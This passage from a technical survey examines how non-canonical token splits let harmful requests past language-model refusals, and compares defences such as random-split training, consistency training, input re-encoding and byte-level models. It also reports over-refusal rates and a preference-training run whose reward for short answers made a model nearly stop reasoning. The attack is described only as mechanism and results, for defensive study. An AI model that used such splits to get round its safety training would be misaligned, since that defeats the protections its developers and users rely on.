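Raising these logits prevented nearly all unsafe responses. Blocking the tokens had a much smaller effect, so the model could often respond safely without them. The test used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how often the higher logits would make the model refuse harmless ones.

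A method finds more safety tokens when it examines more of the response. When *SafeSteer* (2026) examined only the first response token, it found opening words such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". With longer responses, it also found words from the model's explanation of why it was refusing.

Later fine-tuning can make a model less safe, even when the data is harmless. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, the probability of its safety tokens fell along with its rate of safe responses. Their method, PACT, adds a KL penalty that applies only to safety tokens and leaves other tokens free to change. It kept unsafe responses below 10% on one safety benchmark and below 30% on another, with about the same task accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning. When Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset,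 its rate of unsafe responses under harmful splits rose from 40% to 50%.

### Training on random splits

The obvious remedy is to include unusual splits in training. Methods for this already exist, but their developers designed them for other purposes. BPE-dropout skips merges at random. StochasTok (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) encodes the text normally, then repeatedly replaces a random token with two smaller ones. With the toy vocabulary, it could turn "hug" + "s" into "h" + "ug" + "s". Sims and colleagues designed it to help models with tasks such as counting letters and adding long numbers. Unlike BPE-dropout, it works with any tokenizer and never produces a token outside the original vocabulary.

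*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* tests whether fine-tuning on random splits protects a model against unusual splits. A one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on word puzzles in canonical tokens solved 94% of them. Its accuracy fell by 29.8 points when the puzzles were split randomly, and to 6.1% under adversarial splits, which are chosen to cause mistakes. Fine-tuning on random splits eliminated the drop on random splits and raised accuracy on adversarial splits to 69.6%.

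Those best results came from a new sampling method that can produce any valid split. StochasTok cannot produce every split, because it divides tokens in two at each step. To reach "re" + "vol" + "ution", it would first need "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary. In further tests, covering more of the possible splits made models more robust, but choosing evenly among the same splits did not. BPE-dropout also helped, but its strength is hard to control. With half the merges skipped, the number of extra splits in one sentence varied between 6 and 44.

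All of these tests used questions with known answers, so they don't show whether a model still refuses. Wolf and colleagues tested refusals after training OLMo 2 with StochasTok at different rates, splitting both prompts and replies.

| Splitting rate | Training tokens, relative to canonical | Unsafe responses under harmful splits | Non-canonical tokens in the model's own output |
|---|---|---|---|
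| 0 | 1.00 | 41.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 20.5% | 5.9% |
| 1.7 | 2.07 | 11.5% | 83.7% |
| 5.5 | 3.31 | 4.5% | 42.2% |

More splitting made refusals more reliable, but the model also began to write in fragmented tokens. Writing this way would make retokenization drift far more common than in ordinary models, where it affects few output tokens.

### Split the prompt, not the reply

Wolf and colleagues prove two propositions that explain why models trained this way write in fragments and how to avoid it. The first concerns splitting the text that the model has to predict. Let $q(v \mid \text{text})$ be the probability that the training software splits a text into the tokens $v$. The average training loss is then

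$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(v)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(\text{text})] + \mathbb{E}\big[H(q(\cdot \mid \text{text}))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid \text{text}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \text{text})\big)\big]$$

This follows from writing the probability of a token sequence as the probability of its text times the probability of that split given the text. The KL term becomes zero if the model learns to split text with the same probabilities as the training software. The entropy $H$ of the software's random choices remains even then, which raises the minimum loss.

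For example, suppose the correct reply is "hugs" 30% of the time. If training always uses the canonical split, a perfect model has a loss of $-\log 0.3 = 1.20$ nats on that word. If training chooses evenly among the word's three splits, a perfect model gives each a probability of 0.1, and its loss rises by $\log 3 = 1.10$ to 2.30 nats. The model also learns to use a non-canonical split two out of every three times it writes "hugs".

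The second proposition concerns splitting only the prompt. Let $x$ be the prompt, $v$ a random split of it and $y$ the text of the reply, with canonical tokens $\tau(y)$. The true probabilities of the replies are $\mu$. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(\tau(y) \mid v)] = H(y \mid x) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid v)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}[-\log p(\tau(y) \mid y, v)]$$

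$H(y \mid x)$ is the uncertainty about the reply once the prompt is known. The KL term measures the model's error in predicting the reply, and the last term is the loss added by giving probability to non-canonical tokenizations of the reply. Both terms are zero for a perfect model, so the minimum loss is $H(y \mid x)$, as in ordinary training. Splitting the prompt differently doesn't change this minimum, because the split depends only on the prompt's text and so adds no information about the reply.

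This second result applies to the best possible model. A real model has limited capacity and a short training run, so it can still lose other abilities while it learns to read unusual splits.

### How consistency training works

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it already responds to the original. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies it to prompts with misleading additions, such as a user's wrong guess at the answer. The training targets are the model's own replies to the prompt without the addition. This avoids using replies from an older model, which can lower the new model's quality or teach it an outdated policy. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to attention weights and activations inside feed-forward networks.

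Unusual splits are an especially clear case of a change that should make no difference, because the prompt's words stay the same. With a misleading addition, a developer has to decide that the added words shouldn't matter.

In the main version used by Wolf and colleagues, each training prompt goes through four steps:

1. A frozen copy of the model, the reference, reads the prompt in canonical tokens and writes a reply of up to 128 tokens.
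2. The software draws eight random splits of the prompt. On average they have 3.6 times as many tokens as the canonical version.
3. The model in training reads each split $v_i$, followed by the reference's reply. At every position of the reply, the software compares the two models' predictions for the next token:

$$d_i = \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid \tau(x), y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid v_i, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})\big)$$

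4. The model trains on the two splits with the largest differences and on the canonical prompt, whose difference is $d_0$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{d_0 + d_{(1)} + d_{(2)}}{3}$$

If $d_0$ is 0.1 and the two largest differences are 2.0 and 1.4, the loss is 1.17. Including the canonical prompt discourages the model from changing its normal behaviour. Training on all eight splits worked about as well, so choosing the two largest mainly saves computation.

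Another version compares hidden states at the last prompt token, in every layer, and does not use the reply. Neither version uses safety labels or human-written answers. The prompts came from a pool of 320 harmful requests, none of which were in the test, and about 3,800 ordinary instructions.

### How much it helped

The table shows the results for OLMo 2 7B. Each model was tested on harmful splits chosen for it. The last column shows how often each model refused 250 harmless prompts that look harmful.

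| Training | Unsafe responses under harmful splits | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Own replies, canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| Consistency training, ordinary prompts only | 31.5% | 4.5% |
| StochasTok, splitting rate 0.3 | 20.5% | 10.8% |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca answers and the model's own refusals, split prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Consistency training, next-token predictions | 2.0% | 6.8% |
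| Consistency training, hidden states | 3.8% | 6.4% |

The control model, trained on its own replies to canonical prompts, gave unsafe responses 32.5% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the split prompts rather than the extra training. The splits also had to be fine enough, since 16.5% of responses were unsafe when the training prompts had only 1.28 times as many tokens as the canonical ones.

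The training data also had to include harmful requests. Training on ordinary prompts alone moved the final-layer hidden states of differently split harmful requests about three-quarters of the way to those of their canonical versions, yet the rate of unsafe responses stayed at 31.5%. The refusal probe classified 33.3% of the requests correctly, hardly more than before. The remaining quarter of the distance presumably included much of the refusal signal. When training included harmful requests, the same probe classified 92.1% correctly after consistency training on next-token predictions and 98.4% after consistency training on hidden states. Since the researchers had trained this probe before any consistency training, the refusal signal must still lie in its original direction.

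The hidden-state version corrects the model only at the last prompt token, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer, yet it still prevents most of the unsafe responses. This supports the idea that refusals depend on the start of the reply.

More splits of each prompt can't make up for having fewer prompts, at least when training compares next-token predictions. Llama 3.2 3B gave 2.2% unsafe responses after training on the full set of prompts, 6.0% with an eighth of the prompts and no extra splits, and 20.6% with an eighth of the prompts and eight times as many splits of each. Part of the increase from extra splits may come from the loss formula, which gives the canonical prompt less weight as the number of splits grows. But a version that compared hidden states at the last prompt token and throughout the reply used the same weighting and was hardly affected.

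### What consistency training costs

On Llama 3.2 3B, both versions of the training in the table below reduced unsafe responses under harmful splits from 32.0% to 1.5% or less. On Gemma 3 4B, the rate fell from 38.5% to 9.5% with next-token predictions and to 4.0% with hidden states. The table shows other effects of the same training. "Added text" is the share of unsafe responses when an attacker appends text to the request, which changes its wording as well as its tokens. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Benchmark scores for trained models are shown as changes in percentage points.

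| Model and training | Added text | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, none | 65.5% | 59.7 | 82.3 | 68.2 |
| Next-token predictions | 81.6% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Hidden states | 45.5% | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, none | 41.0% | 57.5 | 75.9 | 69.3 |
| Next-token predictions | 22.5% | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Hidden states | 17.0% | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, none | 46.5% | 53.2 | 74.5 | 73.0 |
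| Next-token predictions | 73.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| Hidden states | 24.5% | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |

Training on next-token predictions made OLMo 2 and Gemma more vulnerable to added text. Training on hidden states made all three models less vulnerable, but it severely damaged Gemma's mathematics and Llama's general knowledge. Part of Gemma's apparent improvement is misleading. After this training, 41% of its replies to requests with added text were degenerate, such as a single word repeated many times, and Wolf and colleagues counted these as safe. About 42% of the other replies were unsafe, not far below the original 46.5%.

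The protection did extend to spelling mistakes. Random character errors raised the original OLMo 2's rate of unsafe responses from 0 to 19.5%. The two consistency-trained models stayed at or below 1%, although their training contained no such errors. This fits Zheng and colleagues' suggestion that models treat unusual splits as misspellings. Training on ordinary prompts alone did not help here either, and the rate rose to 26.5%.

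After training, Llama's refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 6% to 19% when the training used next-token predictions and to 11% when it used hidden states. Gemma's rate did not rise. Training on harmful requests alone led to much more over-refusal, with OLMo 2 refusing 46.5% of ordinary instructions.

Results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed. The rate of unsafe responses under harmful splits ranged from 1% to 3% over three runs with next-token predictions, and from 1% to 8% with hidden states, so the experiment can't show which protects better. The 23.5% refusal rate for fine-tuning on Alpaca answers came from one run, and two others gave 9.2% and 11.0%.

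A newer form of consistency training might reduce the loss of ability. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) have the model being trained write its own reply to the altered prompt. A frozen copy that sees the original prompt then scores each token, much as the teacher does in on-policy distillation. Training on fixed replies lowered one model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 by 28 points, and the new method largely avoided such losses. It also kept models safe against about 99% of reworded harmful requests, compared with 87% for fixed replies. Han and colleagues did not test unusual splits, but their method needs only pairs of prompts, so a developer could pair the canonical split of each prompt with a random split of the same text.

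### Encoding every input afresh

A provider that controls encoding can use a much simpler defence, which is to decode the tokens it receives and encode the text again. This replaces $v$ with $\tau(\kappa(v))$, the canonical tokenization. The model then never receives the harmful split, and its abilities stay the same because no training is needed. A chat service that accepts only text already encodes every request itself. Wolf and colleagues note that harmful splits are a threat only where users can supply token IDs, either by running an open model themselves or through a provider's interface that accepts them.

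Interfaces that accept token IDs let agent developers avoid retokenization drift. A provider can keep this benefit by re-encoding only the parts of a conversation that come from users and tools, and leaving the model's sampled tokens unchanged. For open models, the protection has to be in the weights, because anyone who runs the model can skip the re-encoding.

Re-encoding also can't correct a problem in the canonical tokenization. If the canonical tokenization of a request contains a glitch token, re-encoding the text produces the same token.

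## Would models that read bytes avoid these problems?

Some researchers remove the subword vocabulary and have the model read and write bytes. A plain byte model has only one way to encode a text, which rules out non-canonical tokenization and nearly all glitch tokens. But it makes about four times as many choices per answer, so credit assignment gets no easier. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether byte models reliably refuse harmful requests, either.

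### Three designs

A plain byte model is an ordinary language model whose vocabulary contains the 256 byte values and a few special symbols. A subword token covers about four bytes on average, so a byte model has to run its whole network about four times as often for the same text. *Byte Language Models* (2026) argues that this extra computation is useful, and that such models learn to group bytes internally. With a fixed amount of compute, however, the model has to be much smaller to handle the longer sequences.

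The other two designs group bytes into patches. A small network reads every byte, a large network runs once per patch, and another small network converts the result back into bytes.

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT; Pagnoni, Pasunuru et al., 2024) groups bytes into patches and starts a new patch wherever the next byte is hard to predict. A separate byte model with 100 million parameters estimates the entropy of the next byte at each position, and a new patch starts wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold. In "George R.R. Martin", the "G" is a patch of its own, and the "e" starts another that runs to the end of the name because the rest is easy to predict.

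H-Net learns its boundaries together with the rest of the model. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, calculate a boundary score for each byte by comparing it with the byte before:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{q_t \cdot k_{t-1}}{\lVert q_t \rVert\,\lVert k_{t-1} \rVert}\right)$$

where $q_t$ and $k_{t-1}$ are vectors that the model computes from its internal states at the two positions. The score is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions, and H-Net places a boundary at 0.5 or more. A yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient, so H-Net blends each uncertain patch with the patches before it. At a score of 0.6, the result is 60% the new patch and 40% the earlier blend, which lets ordinary training adjust the boundaries. An extra loss term keeps the average patch near a target length. A two-stage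 H-Net then groups the patches into larger ones.

### Accuracy and altered spelling

The table compares byte models with subword models trained with the same compute. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage, so guessing scores 25%. The altered versions change capitalization, drop or repeat characters, or put spaces between letters. Each cell gives the subword model's accuracy first.

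| Byte model | Benchmark average (%) | HellaSwag (%) | HellaSwag, altered spelling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain byte Transformer | 53.3 / 44.1 | 54.5 / 40.5 | 30.9 / 30.7 |
| BLT, 8 billion parameters | 60.0 / 61.1 | 79.1 / 80.6 | 56.9 / 64.3 |
| H-Net, two stages, 1.6 billion | 55.5 / 58.2 | 58.0 / 62.2 | 32.3 / 40.9 |

The plain model in the first row had 210 million parameters, compared with 760 million for the subword model. It lost less accuracy when the spelling changed, but its accuracy had been so much lower beforehand that the two models ended up equally accurate.

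H-Net's advantage over the subword model depended on how the text was changed. It scored 61.7% on text in capitals, compared with 43.0% for the subword model, but had no advantage when the capitals also had a space after every letter (31.1% and 31.6%).

Subword models can also become robust to spelling changes. Llama 3.1, a subword model trained on about 16 times as much text as BLT, matched BLT's score of 64.3% on the altered versions. More text did not help it edit spelling, though. On CUTE, a test with tasks such as swapping two letters, BLT scored 54.1% and Llama 3.1 scored 20.0%.

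### Converting an existing model

Training a competitive model from scratch is expensive, so the strongest recent byte models start from subword models. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3 7B into a model that works on patches. They first trained the small networks to imitate the original on 9.8 billion tokens of text, then trained the whole model on 39.3 billion, which is less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget.

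Bolmo averaged 65.5% on multiple-choice science questions, close to Olmo 3's 66.3% and far above the 49.0% of a BLT model of similar size. It was better than Olmo 3 at character tasks (75.1% compared with 56.0%) and worse at mathematics (48.9% compared with 55.3%). Bolmo's training data included exercises like those in the character tests, but Olmo 3 still did worse than Bolmo on these tests after training on the same data. Bolmo generated about 125 bytes per second, compared with 150 for Olmo 3.

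*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) uses a similar two-stage process to produce models in the style of H-Net. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3.8-27B into a plain byte model without patches. Qwen's vocabulary already contained the 256 bytes, so they deleted the longer tokens, left the rest of the network unchanged and continued training for about 1,430 GPU-hours. The table shows results when the models answered without reasoning first.

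| Measure | Original | Byte version |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 79.4% | 78.1% |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 81.9% | 76.2% |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 88.1% | 83.4% |
| CUTE (English spelling) | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| Identifying Chinese homophones | 96.5% | 57.5% |
| English characters per second | 115 | 24 |

The byte version kept most of the original model's ability but was about five times slower. It also took 30 seconds to start answering a 65,536-byte Chinese prompt, compared with 4.5 seconds for the original. Part of that gap comes from the byte version's less optimised software.

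### One encoding for every text

The word "hugs" had three tokenizations with the toy vocabulary, but its bytes are always 104, 117, 103, 115. The harmful splits that Wolf and colleagues used are therefore impossible in a plain byte model. But text that looks the same to a reader can still differ in bytes. For example, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent.

Byte models also avoid some of the smaller problems. Every marked span begins and ends at a byte boundary, so a fact-checker's mark on "1625" covers exactly four bytes. Loss per byte is directly comparable between plain byte models because there is no tokenizer to correct for.

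Retokenization drift is rarer in byte models but still occurs. Chat templates and rewritten tool calls change the text itself, so they would affect a byte model too. Byte models can also write invalid text, for example by following the first byte of a Chinese character with a byte that can't come next. Decoding usually replaces the invalid sequence with a standard error symbol, and encoding that symbol gives different bytes from those the model chose. Zhang and colleagues block invalid bytes during generation, but a trainer should still keep the sampled bytes.

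A byte model reads the glitch token " SolidGoldMagikarp" as 18 familiar bytes. It can still have learned too little about a sequence of familiar bytes, as the homophone scores show. The Qwen conversion used only Chinese and English text. In a small test of 22 languages, the byte version copied a sentence correctly in all of them but answered a simple question correctly in only 13. The original model answered correctly in all 22.

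Bolmo could inherit glitch tokens from Olmo 3. At each byte, it adds the embedding of the longest subword in Olmo 3's vocabulary that ends there. If the model never learned what that subword means, the input still includes the subword's poor embedding.

### A 100-byte sentence

Suppose a sentence has 100 bytes, a subword model writes it in 25 tokens, and a byte model gives it the same total probability as the subword model does. The table shows the earlier calculations for both models, with an end-of-text symbol after the sentence.

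| Quantity | 25 tokens | 100 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that share one score | 25 | 100 |
| Weight on the text's log-probability, plain sum | 1 | 1 |
| Average entropy per choice if the total is 10 nats | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weight with which the final residual reaches the first choice, decay 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.006 |
| The same, with groups of five | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Weight on the text's log-probability, GRPO | 0.04 | 0.01 |
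| GSPO ratio when the text's total log-ratio is 0.3 | 1.0121 | 1.0030 |

The chain rule still holds, so the plain sum gives both versions the same weight. Most of the extra choices, such as the last letters of a long word, are nearly certain.

The settings matter more, because developers chose them for tokens. A decay of 0.95 leaves the first byte with almost none of the final residual, but raising the decay to about 0.987 would restore the weight of 0.28. GSPO's clipping limits would also have to be about four times as tight. GRPO's smaller weight is less of a problem, because every response in the batch is in bytes and all the updates shrink by a similar factor.

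None of these adjustments identifies which of the 100 bytes should get credit for the reward. Grouping bytes into patches doesn't solve this either, because BLT, H-Net and Bolmo still choose one byte at a time. A trainer could treat each patch as a macro action, which would bring the number of decisions back to about 25, but the advantages would then depend on where the model puts the patch boundaries.

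### Boundaries that move

Learned boundaries depend on the surrounding text. Pagnoni and colleagues found that BLT's patches grew longer in repetitive material, such as a list of multiple-choice questions, because repetition makes the next byte easier to predict. They called this "entropy drift" and reduced it by restarting the entropy estimate at every new line and placing boundaries at sudden rises in entropy. H-Net mostly places boundaries at spaces, but when Hwang and colleagues removed the spaces, it still often separated the words.

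A user who supplies token IDs can choose the tokens, but a user who supplies only bytes can't directly choose the patches. Changing the text around a request might still change how the model groups the request's bytes into patches. Whether this affects refusals is unknown.

Bolmo reintroduces a problem that more closely resembles non-canonical tokenization. A subword tokenizer looks ahead before it splits a word, so it may end a token after "Wor" in "Wor!" but not in "World!". Bolmo therefore looks one byte ahead when it places boundaries in a prompt. It can't do this while generating text because the next byte doesn't exist yet. Instead, its output vocabulary contains every byte twice, once with a boundary after it and once without.

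The four bytes of "hugs" therefore have 16 possible output sequences. Training should concentrate probability on one of them, but a trainer that stores only the text would lose the boundaries that the policy generated. The model may also group some bytes differently when it reads its own answer on the next turn.

### Byte probabilities from an ordinary model

A developer can also leave the subword model as it is and calculate the probability of each next byte from its token probabilities. This helps when a prompt ends in the middle of a word. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OLMo 2 1B assigns " world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello". If the prompt is "Hello wor", the probability of "ld" is only 0.0005, because the tokenizer encodes " world" as a single token and the word was never split this way in training.

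Their method, ByteSampler, lists the canonical token sequences that begin with the prompt's text, allowing the last token to extend past its end. It then adds up their probabilities according to the next byte. Suppose the prompt is "hu" and the toy vocabulary allows three continuations:

| Token sequence | Probability | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| hug | 0.06 | g |
| h + un | 0.03 | n |
| h + u + b | 0.01 | b |

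Dividing by the total of 0.10 gives "g" a probability of 60%, "n" 30% and "b" 10%. Encoding the prompt as "h" + "u" would make "g" very unlikely, because "h" + "u" + "g" is not canonical.

*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact method and a faster approximation. On Hayase and colleagues' test prompts, which averaged 23.5 tokens, the exact method would have needed about $2 \times 10^{30}$ token evaluations. ByteSampler avoids this by ignoring non-canonical sequences. It needed 0.72 more evaluations than ordinary use, compared with 2.09 more for the method in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) when that method reused earlier calculations.

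ByteSampler adds negligible computation if the developer uses it once, at the end of the prompt, and then returns to normal generation. Generating byte by byte adds computation at every byte. For the 100-byte sentence, this adds up to 72 evaluations to the usual 25, for a total of up to 97, about as many as a plain byte model needs.

Byte probabilities also allow comparisons between models with different tokenizers. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) gives the student a temporary output layer for bytes, trains it to match the teacher's byte probabilities, and removes the layer afterwards. But the underlying models still read tokens, so these methods don't repair glitch tokens or change what the models learned in safety training.

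### Feedback training and refusals

Few studies have applied feedback training to byte models. Minixhofer and colleagues took the weight changes that reinforcement learning had produced in Olmo 3 and added them to Bolmo, a byte model. Bolmo's IFEval score rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the trained Olmo 3's 66.9%, but the reinforcement learning had been done on a model that reads tokens. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses rewards to learn where to put token boundaries, not to train a model on people's preferences.

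Zhang and colleagues provide the closest example. They tried to stop their byte model from repeating itself by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The share of bad samples fell from 11.9% to 7.7%, but accuracy on school mathematics also fell, from 97.7% to 80.7%. Fine-tuning on the model's own good answers before DPO brought accuracy back to 92.7%.

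A further round of training cut bad samples to 0.2%, mostly because the model had nearly stopped reasoning. Of 252 reasoning passages, 211 were shorter than 60 characters. The researchers had marked the shortest good answers as preferred, so the training rewarded being brief as well as not repeating. A subword model trained this way could also learn to skip most of its reasoning.

None of this work trained a byte model to refuse harmful requests, and converting an existing model to read bytes may not preserve its refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions made OLMo 2 less safe under harmful splits, and conversion involves far more training than that.

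Robustness to misspelling doesn't show that a model is safe. HellaSwag measures whether a model still understands altered text, and a model that understands a misspelled harmful request better may also answer it more competently. A direct test would give a byte model and the subword model it was converted from the same harmful requests, spelled correctly and incorrectly, and compare how often each refuses.
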